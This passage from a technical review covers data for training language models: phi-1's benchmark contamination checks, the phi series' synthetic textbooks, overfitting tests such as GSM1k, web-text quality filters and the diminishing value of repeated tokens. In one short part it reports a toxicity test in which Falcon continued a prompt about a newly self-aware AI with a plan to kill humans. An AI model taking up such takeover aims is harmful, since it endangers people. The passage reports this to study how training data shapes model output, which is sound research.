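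The pruning also covered only the exercises. According to course slides by Sun and Clark, one of the conference reviewers' main criticisms of the paper was that test problems might have leaked into the pretraining data. The worry is reasonable, since Yang and colleagues found variants of 31 HumanEval problems in a sample of The Stack. But they also found variants of 26 in a sample of StarCoder's training data, so such leaks probably don't explain much of the difference between phi-1 and StarCoder.

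### Fifty new problems

Gunasekar and colleagues also responded to the charge of contamination in a second way. A separate team, with no access to the exercises or the finished model, wrote 50 problems meant to be unlike anything in real code or coding courses. One problem is to write a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares the entries at even positions, drops those below a threshold and removes duplicates. GPT-4 graded the logic of each solution from 0 to 10, so nobody had to write tests.

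| Model | Parameters | New problems | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 1.3B | 52% | 51% |
| StarCoder | 15.5B | 51% | 34% |
| phi-1-small | 350M | 45% | 45% |
| CodeGen-Mono | 16.1B | 38% | 29% |
| phi-1-base | 1.3B | 37% | 29% |

The paper describes phi-1's score on the new problems as significantly higher than StarCoder's, but the difference is one point, compared with 17 on HumanEval. This suggests that HumanEval exaggerated phi-1's advantage, though matching a model 12 times its size was still impressive in 2023.

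Problems designed to be unfamiliar give better evidence that the exercises helped. phi-1 scored 15 points higher than phi-1-base on these problems, compared with about 21 points higher on HumanEval, so most of the benefit carried over. However, the new problems have the same format as HumanEval, and a grader that reads code without running it can miss errors.

### Results from other researchers

Gu and colleagues built CRUXEval to test whether models that write code can also follow it. It has 800 short Python functions. In one task the model predicts what a function will return for a given input, and in the other it finds an input that produces a given output. Even GPT-4 predicted the wrong output for a function that removes any trailing "a"s from a string and then any trailing "e"s. Given "xxxxaaee", the function returns "xxxxaa", because the string doesn't end in "a" when the first step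 runs.

phi-1 predicted 23.3% of outputs and 13.9% of inputs correctly, the lowest scores of the models tested. StarCoder's base model managed 33.3% and 31.6%. phi-1 had beaten most larger models on HumanEval, so Gu and colleagues suggest that training on text distilled from GPT models may improve HumanEval scores without teaching other kinds of reasoning about code. Size is an obvious alternative, because nearly all the other models had at least 6.7 billion parameters. It probably isn't the full explanation, as phi-1.5, a successor of the same size, found 24.1% of the inputs.

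Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *LNE-Blocking*, looked for memorised answers by blocking a model's most likely token at the first few positions of each answer, so that it has to begin differently. The method blocks more tokens when the model is more confident. A model that can solve a problem without relying on a memorised answer should often still reach a solution from a different start. With blocking, phi-1's HumanEval score fell from 52.4% to 27.4%, while Llama 2 7B's fell from 12.8% to 9.8%. Hou and colleagues think phi-1 may have overfitted to its curated and synthetic data.

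This evidence is weaker than it looks. The method interferes most with confident models, and a model can be confident because it is good at the task. phi-1 also handles unusual prompts poorly, so a strange opening might confuse it even on problems it hadn't memorised.

### The limits of phi-1

Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledge most of phi-1's weaknesses, many of which follow from the choice of data. The model works only in Python and is weak at using less common packages. Microsoft reports in the model's documentation that 99.8% of the scripts in the fine-tuning data use only six basic packages, and recommends that users check by hand any code that relies on others. A filter for educational value doesn't select for secure code, and Microsoft also warns that the model can introduce security flaws and frequently writes incorrect code.

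phi-1 is sensitive to wording too. When a prompt stated that a point's x-coordinate "stays unchanged", the model set x to zero, but it got this right when the phrase was "stays at x". It could write a neural network with three layers but failed when the same request specified four, and adding a line that imports the PyTorch library tended to fix the problem. Grammatical mistakes in a prompt also made its answers much worse. Gunasekar and colleagues attribute this to the uniform style of the training data, and suspect that the filter removed text that would have helped the model with ordinary language. Messy text may be a poor way to learn algorithms and still be useful for learning what people mean.

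Microsoft kept some details of how it generated the synthetic textbooks and exercises secret for commercial reasons, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly or check how varied the data was. phi-1 slightly outscored its teacher, GPT-3.5, on HumanEval, by 50.6% to 47%, which shows that a narrow student can match its teacher on a narrow task. But, as with TinyStories, the method needs a capable teacher that learned from a far larger corpus. phi-1 is therefore good evidence that the results of one large training run can be partly reused to train smaller models, but much weaker evidence that good data makes scale unnecessary.

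### HumanEval today

phi-1's score is now of historical interest. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August 2026, puts the best models at 95% or more on both HumanEval and MBPP, with most of the remaining errors due to flaws in the tests themselves. Developers of leading models have moved to benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model has to resolve 500 real issues reported in existing Python projects.

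HumanEval is now used mainly to test small models and compare training methods. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) uses it but acknowledges that it is relatively easy by 2025 standards. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of pretraining, pairs it with EvalPlus, which adds many more tests to each HumanEval problem, so code that handles only the obvious cases no longer passes.

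## From phi-1.5 to phi-4: textbook-style data for general reasoning

phi-1 only wrote Python functions. In September 2023, three months after its release, the same group at Microsoft Research tried the recipe on common sense and general knowledge. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, describe phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters and the same architecture as phi-1. Its training data combined phi-1's 7 billion tokens with about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic textbooks on subjects such as science, daily activities and how people understand one another. Li and colleagues picked 20,000 topics for the textbooks and put samples of web text into the prompts to vary the output. The only human-written part of the corpus was phi-1's filtered code.

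### Synthetic text against filtered web text

To measure what the synthetic text contributed, the researchers trained two more models with the same architecture. They trained phi-1.5-web-only on web pages and code that had passed a filter like phi-1's, and phi-1.5-web on a mix of about 40% filtered web text, 40% new synthetic text and 20% code data from phi-1.

| Test | Web only | Synthetic (phi-1.5) | Mixed | Llama 2 7B |
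|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 60.4% | 73.4% | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| HellaSwag | 47.8% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 57.1% |
| MMLU | 30.9% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 45.3% |
| HumanEval | 17.2% | 34.1% | 41.4% | 12.8% |

In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two people or things a sentence refers to, so guessing gives 50%. In HellaSwag, it chooses which of four endings best fits a description of an everyday scene. The synthetic text raised the WinoGrande score by 13 points and doubled the HumanEval score, but it made no difference on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 was well ahead of all three small models. Li and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag depends more on memorised knowledge than on reasoning. If so, the synthetic text improved reasoning but added few of the ordinary facts that a larger model learns from the web.

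Adding web text to the synthetic text helped most with code, where the mixed model solved about 12 more of the 164 HumanEval problems than phi-1.5. But the mixed model also trained on 300 billion tokens, twice as many as phi-1.5, so some of its lead may come from longer training.

Li and colleagues describe phi-1.5's coding ability as quite close to phi-1's, which is generous, since phi-1.5's HumanEval score is nearer to phi-1-base's 29% than to phi-1's 50.6%.

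### The first link to alignment

Microsoft released phi-1.5 as a base model, without instruction tuning or safety training. It could still follow simple instructions and hold a basic conversation, and Li and colleagues tentatively attributed this to the exercises and answers in the textbooks. If they are right, the format of pretraining text can teach a model a little of what developers usually leave to post-training.

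Li and colleagues also tested whether textbook data made phi-1.5 less toxic. A chat model can refuse to finish a sentence about why some group of people is inferior, but a base model has to continue it. They wrote 86 provocative prompts and marked each completion by hand as a pass, a fail or a sign that the model hadn't understood. phi-1.5 failed 34 prompts, Llama 2 7B failed 54 and Falcon-7B, another open model, failed 50. phi-1.5 also misunderstood fewer prompts, and it failed about 42% of those it understood, compared with 74% for Llama 2 and 72% for Falcon.

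One prompt is written in the voice of an AI that has just become self-aware, and it breaks off just before the AI names its first action. Falcon continued with a plan to kill the humans. In Llama 2's continuation, the AI wanted to find out what it was made of. In phi-1.5's, the AI said it would try to understand the intentions behind the directives it had received, and the text then digressed into an essay on theory of mind, the ability to recognise that other people have their own thoughts.

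The synthetic textbooks covered theory of mind, so phi-1.5 was probably just imitating them, as Falcon was imitating science fiction. The example suggests that what a base model writes about AI depends on its training data. Tice and colleagues later tested this idea with controlled corpora.

The 86-prompt test is weak evidence that textbook data reduces toxicity. Li and colleagues, who built phi-1.5, wrote the prompts and graded the answers themselves. Llama 2 and Falcon differ from phi-1.5 in size, architecture and length of training as well as in training data. A comparison with phi-1.5-web-only would have been much better, but Li and colleagues give hand-graded results only for phi-1.5 and the two larger models.

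The teacher model may also matter. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes the earlier phi models as largely distilled from GPT-4, which had already been through safety training. Phi-1.5 could therefore have inherited some of its better behavior from OpenAI's conventional alignment work.

### Why synthetic text might teach better

phi-2 followed later in 2023 and phi-3 in April 2024. The phi-3 models trained in two phases, mostly on filtered web text and then mostly on synthetic text with a little of the most carefully filtered web text. phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, used synthetic text throughout. Its developers give two reasons why such text might teach a model more than human writing does.

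One is that people don't write in the order they think. Someone who has solved a maths problem may put the answer at the top of the page, and a model learning from that page has to predict the answer before seeing any of the working. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so its solutions proceed in steps that another model can follow.

The other reason is that synthetic text looks more like what the model will later write. If a fact appears only in forum posts, the model may learn that it is unlikely to come up in a conversation with an assistant. Rewriting the fact in an assistant's style makes it easier for the model to recall when a user asks.

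Both arguments are about the form of the text. They give no reason to expect synthetic text to contain more facts, so we should expect it to help with reasoning more than with knowledge.

phi-4's synthetic text also depended heavily on human writing. The developers built 50 types of synthetic dataset, about 400 billion tokens in all, starting from passages in web pages, books and code. They found that small errors in a source could badly damage the text derived from it. They also found questions written by people to be substantially more effective than synthetic questions.

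To select questions of useful difficulty, phi-4's developers had a model answer each one several times. They discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or too vague if none did. For the rest, they treated the most common answer as correct. For code, they often started with a real program, had a model write an instruction that might have produced it, and kept the pair only if a program regenerated from the instruction closely matched the original.

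### Training with no web pages

While preparing phi-4, the developers compared repeating synthetic text with adding new web text. They continued training partly trained models for a fixed number of tokens, making either 4 or 12 passes over the same synthetic data and filling the remainder with fresh web text. The models trained with 12 passes scored higher on MMLU, despite training on less new text.

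This result led them to train a 13-billion-parameter model with no web pages, making more than 20 passes over each source. They trained another version equally on synthetic text and rewritten web pages. The table shows how far each scored above or below phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on both web and synthetic text.

| Test | Synthetic only | Synthetic and web rewrites |
|---|---|---|
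| MMLU | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| HumanEval | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | −14.8 | −7.7 |

Models trained only on synthetic text also hallucinated (made up false statements) more often. We would expect this if synthetic text improves how the training data is written without adding to the facts it contains. A textbook repeatedly explains the central ideas of a subject, while the web mentions many minor people, places and events only once or twice each. Web rewrites keep some of those details, which would explain why adding them halved the drop in TriviaQA scores.

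The gains in code and maths are harder to interpret. The synthetic mixture for the 13-billion-parameter models was newer than phi-3's and included new sources, so some of the improvement may come from better synthetic text rather than from dropping the web pages.

### Ten trillion tokens

phi-4's final mixture put some of the web text back:

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes |
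|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Web rewrites | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

The developers chose these shares by comparing 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens. One mixture with more synthetic text scored 0.8 points higher on average than the one they chose but 3 points lower on TriviaQA, and they accepted the lower average to protect factual knowledge. They noticed that most of the difference between the chosen mixture and those with more synthetic text disappeared after post-training, so small advantages in a base model may not matter much to users of the finished assistant.

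phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens. By the approximation $6ND$, that took about 2,000 times as much compute as phi-1 and around 40% more than Chinchilla, which had five times as many parameters. Its ratio of about 700 tokens per parameter is also far above Chinchilla's 20. phi-4 was small only in the number of its parameters, which makes it cheap to run. Its training is no longer evidence that a small corpus can replace a large one.

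### Strong on science, weak on facts

phi-4's scores on two tests show the trade-off clearly. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions at graduate level, and SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, such as the margin of votes in a 1906 by-election.

| Model | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4, 14B | 56.1 | 3.0 |
| phi-3, 14B | 31.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 42.9 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 49.1 | 20.9 |
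| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 39.4 |

phi-4 beat GPT-4o, one of its teachers, on GPQA. A student that only copied its teacher would struggle to do this. The developers credit their methods of generating data and their post-training. In the later part of post-training, two rounds of training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs raised the GPQA score from 47.3 to 56.1.

The SimpleQA score makes phi-4 look worse than it is, because the developers trained it to decline questions it couldn't answer. Suppose a model always guesses and gets 6% of the questions right. If it learns to decline 94% of them and answers half of the others correctly, its score falls from 6% to about 5.6%, even though it gives far fewer false answers. But this can't explain the gap with GPT-4o. The developers acknowledge that small models answer only 5% to 10% of these questions correctly, and that phi-4's size limits how many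 facts it can store.

Phi-4's pretraining data made it good at explaining things, but it almost never said it didn't know an answer until post-training. The developers ran it several times on trivia questions to find the ones it usually got wrong, and trained it to decline those. They also had GPT-4o write plausible questions with no answer, for example by replacing Amelia Earhart's name with a made-up one in a question about crossing the Atlantic, and trained phi-4 to decline these too.

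The choice of data also affected how well phi-4 followed instructions. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit requirements such as a given format, it scored 63.0, compared with 78.7 for Qwen 2.5 14B. The developers attribute the lower score partly to synthetic data that concentrated on questions and reasoning. The many worked solutions in the training data also made phi-4 tend to answer simple questions at length. Textbook-style data had seemed to help phi-1.5 follow instructions, but learning to explain things doesn't necessarily teach a model to do exactly what a user asks.

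Phi-4's developers addressed safety mainly in post-training. Microsoft's red team, which tries to make models misbehave, found phi-4 similar to the phi-3 models and identified several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with more safety training. The developers didn't repeat the phi-1.5 comparison with web-trained models, so phi-4 adds little evidence on whether synthetic pretraining makes a model safer.

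### Were the phi models overfitted to the tests?

Critics had suspected since phi-1 that synthetic exercises prepared the models for particular benchmarks. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this for maths in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They made a new version of GSM8K, a widely used public set of school word problems, and called it GSM1k. They had people write new problems without help from language models, and kept 1,205 that matched the originals in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

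GSM1k seems to match GSM8K closely. When annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, they picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Annotators working under a time limit solved slightly more of the GSM1k problems than of the GSM8K ones. A model that does worse on GSM1k is therefore probably overfitted to GSM8K.

The phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems than on the benchmark in almost every version and size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, so the benchmark had overstated its ability. But most of that ability was real, since phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

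Leaked test questions may account for only part of the drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also overfit by collecting training data that resembles a benchmark, or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. Training data that resembles the benchmark seems an especially plausible explanation for the phi models, since their developers deliberately generated exercises.

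phi-4's developers replied with a test that nobody could have trained on. The AMC-10 and AMC-12 are American school maths competitions, and the November 2024 round took place after they had collected all of phi-4's training data. phi-4 averaged over 89 points out of 150, roughly what a student would get with 15 of the 25 questions right and the others wrong. It outscored much larger models, though not QwQ, an early reasoning model that averaged 124.5 with more than twice the parameters and four times as many tokens per test.

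The developers disclose that they saw the scores of two other candidates before choosing the final model. All three candidates scored above 89, so this can't have affected the result much. The AMC tests are good evidence that phi-4 hadn't simply memorised answers to competition problems. But they don't refute the GSM1k findings about phi-2 and phi-3, and they cover a subject that the synthetic data emphasised.

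phi-4 scored below both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on Microsoft's own PhiBench, although it had beaten both on GPQA and MATH. It scored 56.2, compared with 72.4 for GPT-4o and 58.7 for GPT-4o-mini. The team wrote PhiBench's questions from scratch and included broader tasks, such as debugging programs and finding errors in proofs. They had also used PhiBench to choose phi-4's data, which should have helped phi-4 if anything. Its lead on the public science and maths tests therefore seems to reflect a real but fairly narrow strength.

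### Textbook-style data since 2025

Microsoft used small phi models in its products, but it is now replacing them. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, reports that Aion Instruct replaced Phi-4-mini as the Edge browser's built-in model in November 2026. Al-Joundi (2026), in *Microsoft Aion Instruct*, announces a similar move from Phi Silica on Windows. Microsoft describes the new model as smaller and faster than Phi-4-mini and about as good at everyday web tasks. These comparisons don't show how much textbook-style data went into it.

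In an independent study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested the idea under more controlled conditions. They trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks had notably higher loss than models trained on unfiltered web text. A mixture with one third textbooks did better than web text alone once training passed about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did worse.

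Rewritten web pages worked better as training data than new textbooks. In long training runs, models trained with rewrites as one third of their data reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web-trained models. The best share of rewrites settled at around 30%, whereas more than half of phi-4's training text was synthetic.

These results don't directly contradict phi-4's, because Kang and colleagues measured loss on English text that excluded code and maths, the two areas where synthetic data had helped phi-4 most. A model trained only on textbooks would predict other kinds of writing less well. Their results agree with the fall on TriviaQA, and together they suggest that synthetic text is useful when added to human writing but can't adequately replace it.

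*BeyondWeb* (2025) also favours rewriting good human text over generating new text, and it varies the style of the rewrites so that the model keeps improving in long training runs. It reports that good synthetic data is hard to make, with "no silver bullet", and that keeping the data effective as models grow is even harder.

The AI company Pleias, by contrast, has dropped ordinary web text altogether. *SYNTH* (2025) describes a corpus built by expanding about 50,000 Wikipedia articles on core topics into problems with worked reasoning, conversations and creative writing. As in TinyStories, random constraints keep the texts varied, such as a ban on the letter "e" in one type of exercise. Models that write the solutions are often given the right answer but have to reason as if they didn't have it, so the text shows the answer being worked out. Pleias reports that the released corpus contains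 about 75 billion tokens.

Pleias's larger model, Baguettotron, has 321 million parameters and was trained on fewer than 200 billion tokens. Pleias reports that, with 10 to 50 times less data than comparable models, it achieved the best results for its size on MMLU, GSM8K and HotPotQA, which tests answering questions using several documents. A 56-million-parameter model called Monad beat random guessing on the same tests.

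The saving is real, but the comparison overstates the data's contribution. Pleias deliberately focused the corpus on the skills that such benchmarks measure and left out code entirely. Both models are also unusually deep, with 80 and 64 layers, and Pleias found that extra layers improved results. The final training runs took under 1,000 GPU hours, but the whole project, including experiments and the generation of the text, took 20,000. Pleias doesn't expect fully synthetic training to produce a rival to the largest models yet.

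phi-4's developers had argued that the order of ideas within a solution matters. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, tested whether the order of sections within a whole book matters too. For each of about 15,000 subjects, their system retrieves passages from a large corpus, groups them by topic, plans a table of contents and writes each section from the retrieved passages. The result was 686,000 textbooks, typically about 44,000 tokens long.

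They then gave five copies of a partly trained model 200 billion tokens of midtraining each, changing only the 8% of the mixture that consisted of books. The averages over 28 benchmarks were:

| Books in the mixture | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole synthetic textbooks | 55.90 |
| Sections from different textbooks, joined at random | 54.89 |
| The same textbooks, split into separate sections | 54.88 |
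| Ordinary books | 54.81 |
| Retrieved documents, rewritten one at a time | 54.73 |

A model trained on whole textbooks scored about a point higher than one trained on the same text split into separate sections, which kept it from looking back at earlier parts of the book. Joining unrelated sections into documents of the same length didn't help, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. Tao and colleagues trained each version only once, so the one-point difference could partly be luck, but whole textbooks also gave the best results when they repeated three of the conditions with Llama 3 8B.

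Training on the split textbooks gave almost exactly the same scores as training on ordinary books, so in this experiment synthetic text beat human-written text only when it was kept as whole, coherent books. Whole textbooks also did slightly better than ordinary books on factual tests, including SimpleQA. This suggests that synthetic data doesn't always cause the loss of knowledge seen in phi-4's synthetic-only experiment, at least when the teacher model writes from retrieved sources and synthetic books make up only 8% of the mixture.

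## Quality filters for web text and the cost of discarding data

The web is the largest source of distinct text for training language models, but much of it is adverts, spam and badly formatted lists. Three open corpora from 2024, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, were all filtered from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but by different methods that kept very different amounts of text. A strict filter leaves better text but less of it, so a long training run has to repeat that text many times.

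### Three ways to filter Common Crawl

FineWeb-Edu's usual threshold of 3 out of 5 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, and a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Models trained on the filtered data scored higher on MMLU and ARC than models trained on FineWeb, which was itself fairly clean. Penedo and colleagues had removed adult sites, duplicates and badly formatted pages from it, and found that each step improved the models.

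Duplicates caused the most trouble. Common Crawl is a series of snapshots of the web, and Penedo and colleagues first kept a single copy of each page across all 96. This left 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the models. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that remained was worse training material than the 90% they had removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online for years and appear in many snapshots, while junk disappears. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot worked better.

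DCLM-Baseline came out of a more systematic comparison. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) set up a contest in which everyone filters the same pool of 240 trillion tokens and trains models with the same recipe, so any difference in scores must come from the data. It compared filters by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens. Its main score is the average of 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

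A model trained on text cleaned only by rules scored 27.5. Keeping the pages that other pages link to most lowered the score to 26.1, while asking a language model whether each page was helpful raised it to 28.6. The best filter, at 30.2, was a fastText classifier, a simple model based on words and pairs of neighbouring words.

Half of the examples used to train the classifier were random web pages. The other half, which served as examples of good text, were answers from a dataset for training assistants and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Models with 6.9 billion parameters scored 3.5 points higher when the classifier was trained on these good examples than when it was trained on a more conventional mix of Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. So in DCLM-Baseline, high quality means something like "resembles a good answer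 to a question".

The classifier keeps the top 10% of the documents that remain after rule-based filtering and the removal of duplicates, which leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original pool. Looser filters produced worse models. When 6.9-billion-parameter models were trained on 138 billion tokens, they scored 41.0 with the top 10% of documents, 39.8 with the top 15% and 38.7 with the top 20%.

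Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, argue that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline are too small for long training runs such as Llama 3.1's, which used 15 trillion tokens. About 80% of the text in each corpus is near-copies of other text in the same corpus, so they estimate that FineWeb-Edu has only 0.2 trillion distinct tokens and DCLM-Baseline 1 trillion.

To keep more, they combined three classifiers. Two work like FineWeb-Edu's but were trained on other models' ratings, and the third is DCLM's. Each ranks all the documents and divides them into 20 groups, and each document keeps the best group it gets from any of the three. Different classifiers select very different pages. On one snapshot, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers both rated highly only 10% of the documents that at least one of them did. Used alone, the two marked 8% and 11% of tokens as high quality, while the combination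 marked 25%. Models trained on the selected text did about equally well, with average scores of 59.0, 58.4 and 59.4 respectively.

Su and colleagues also recovered text that others discard. The usual filtering rules remove 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rates highly, so they stopped applying the rules to those pages. This raised MMLU from 54.1 to 57.5 and left the average of the other tests almost unchanged. They also had a 12-billion-parameter model rewrite the worst pages in the style of Wikipedia and turn the best ones into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. Rewriting the worst pages raised the average score from 52.5 to 54.0, but MMLU fell by about a point. They didn't check whether the rewrites were accurate, so some may have introduced errors.

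### The corpora compared

Su and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each corpus for a trillion tokens. In each run, 73% of the text came from the corpus and the rest came from the same mix of code, papers, books and similar sources.

| Corpus | Tokens | Distinct web tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 2 | 5.4T | 1.1T | 75.4 | 42.4 | 53.2 |
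| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 3 | 1.3T | 0.2T | 70.7 | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8T | 1.0T | 76.3 | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, full | 6.3T | 4.4T | 75.9 | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 1.1T | 0.6T | 76.6 | 59.0 | 60.1 |

Models trained on the two versions of FineWeb-Edu had the same average score. The model trained on the more strictly filtered version did better on school science and worse on everyday scenes, and it saw each distinct token between three and four times during training. DCLM's filter produced much better results than either version. The full Nemotron-CC roughly matched DCLM-Baseline's results and has over four times as much distinct text.

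Models trained on the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC scored highest, but this is weaker evidence for filtering than it seems. Nearly half of that part consists of questions and answers that a model wrote from good pages, and some are multiple-choice, like MMLU's. Leaked test questions are a smaller worry, although none were removed from any of the three corpora before release. When Li and colleagues removed text matching MMLU questions from DCLM-Baseline and retrained, the model's MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7.

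None of these tests compares filtered text with raw web text. The closest is another experiment by Su and colleagues, who trained two models on a trillion tokens each. One used Common Crawl text that included the low-quality documents, and the other used a mix in which the best documents appeared eight times and the rest made up a smaller share. The second model did better, with an average score of 55.8 compared with 52.5, and an MMLU score of 53.4 compared with 48.2.

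### How junk text does harm

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that poor text can reduce how much a model learns from the good text in its training data. Filtering out poor text can therefore be worthwhile even for a developer with enough compute to ignore the wasted training time.

They trained models on biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date and an employer. Because the facts are random, the amount of information in them is easy to calculate. For example, there are 67,200 possible birth dates, so each date contains about 16 bits. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times, in varied wording, stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 1 bit after 100 exposures.

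In the junk experiment, only an eighth of the tokens came from the useful biographies. The rest described people drawn from a set of 100 million, so the model would rarely see the same person twice. Training ran eight times as long so that the model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but it could store only a twentieth as much useful knowledge per parameter as with 100 exposures and no junk. Longer training recovered most of the loss. Capacity rose to a third of that baseline with 300 exposures to each useful fact, and to about three-quarters with 1,000.

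When the other seven-eighths of the training data was junk that described the same 1,000 people over and over, the model learned the useful facts as well as it did without the junk. Junk seems to do harm when it contains facts that are too rare to learn, perhaps because trying to learn them disturbs the parameters that store other facts.

When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the loss of capacity fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With the token and 300 exposures, capacity matched what 100 exposures had given without junk. The training data contained no explanation of the token, so the model must have learned that the text after it was worth remembering. Developers could similarly put the web address, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each page, which would limit the harm from poor pages without discarding any text.

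The experiment probably overstates the harm from ordinary web junk. The junk biographies looked exactly like the useful ones, so the model couldn't tell them apart without the marker, whereas an advert looks quite different from an encyclopedia article. "Junk" also has an unusual meaning here, since the junk biographies were as well written as the useful ones and differed only in being rare. By this definition, an accurate page about a village football club would count as junk, although someone might want the model to know about it.

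### What repeated text is worth

The strictest filter doesn't always produce the best model, because it leaves less text to train on, and a model learns less from text each time it is repeated. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured this effect in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using over 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. A few repetitions did little harm. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion distinct tokens once.

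They assumed that each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before it. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which is closely approximated by

$$D' = U + U R^* \left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and $D'$ is the effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful. The constant $R^*$ sets how quickly repetitions lose their usefulness. A fit to 182 training runs gave 15.4, which means each pass is about 6% less useful than the previous one. $D'$ can never exceed $U(1 + R^*)$, or about 16.4 times the number of distinct tokens.

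Suppose a developer has a pool of 1 trillion tokens and enough compute to train on 2 trillion. A filter that keeps the best 10% leaves 0.1 trillion tokens, so the model makes 20 passes and $R$ is 19:

$$D' = 0.1 + 0.1 \times 15.4 \times \left(1 - e^{-19/15.4}\right) \approx 1.19 \text{ trillion}$$

A filter that keeps the best 50% leaves 0.5 trillion tokens and needs only four passes. With $R$ equal to 3, the same formula gives about 1.86 trillion, which is 1.56 times the strict filter's 1.19 trillion. The strict filter is therefore better only if its average token is worth at least 1.56 times as much as the looser filter's.

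The advantage that the strict filter needs depends heavily on the length of the run:

| Tokens in the run | Effective tokens, best 10% | Effective tokens, best 50% | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 trillion | 0.197 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 1.02 |
| 2 trillion | 1.19 trillion | 1.86 trillion | 1.56 |
| 10 trillion | 1.64 trillion | 5.96 trillion | 3.64 |

In a short training run, almost any improvement in quality justifies the strict filter. But by 10 trillion tokens, a model can gain little more from the strictly filtered text, so that text would have to be more than three and a half times as useful as text from a looser filter to justify the strict one.

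Whether a filter can provide an advantage of 1.56 depends on the test. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, another open corpus, needed about 300 billion, which gives FineWeb-Edu an advantage of nearly eight. But Su and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu's stricter threshold made the model worse on HellaSwag, so no amount of compute would justify using that threshold to improve HellaSwag scores.

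The example also slightly overstates how well the strict filter performs, because extra parameters lose value too when there is little distinct text. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that 0.1 trillion distinct tokens are enough for a model with about 5 billion parameters, and their formula discounts any parameters beyond that.

### When repetition makes a model worse

The formula assumes that another pass over the same data may not improve a model but never makes it worse. Muennighoff and colleagues knew of exceptions, since some of their models got worse partway through training. They excluded such outliers when fitting the formula.

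*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the harm directly. Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared each with a model that saw the same text once and a model that saw the same number of fresh tokens. A second pass was worth between 87% and 102% as much as fresh text. But about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass, which the earlier formula rules out.

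They found that the cost of repetition depends on one quantity, the number of extra passes divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter. Compared with fresh text, repetition adds a loss of about

$$\Delta L = 0.0203\, z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(P - 1)N}{U}$$

where $P$ is the number of passes and $N$ the number of parameters. The loss here is in bits per byte of text, not per token. For a 7-billion-parameter model in the example above, the strict filter's 20 passes would add about 0.03 bits per byte, and the looser filter's four passes would add less than 0.001, too little for Chai and Xiong to have detected. A model that size is about 20 times larger than any they used to fit the formula, so these figures are rough. But the formula makes the strict filter's cost about 40 times the looser filter's at any model size.

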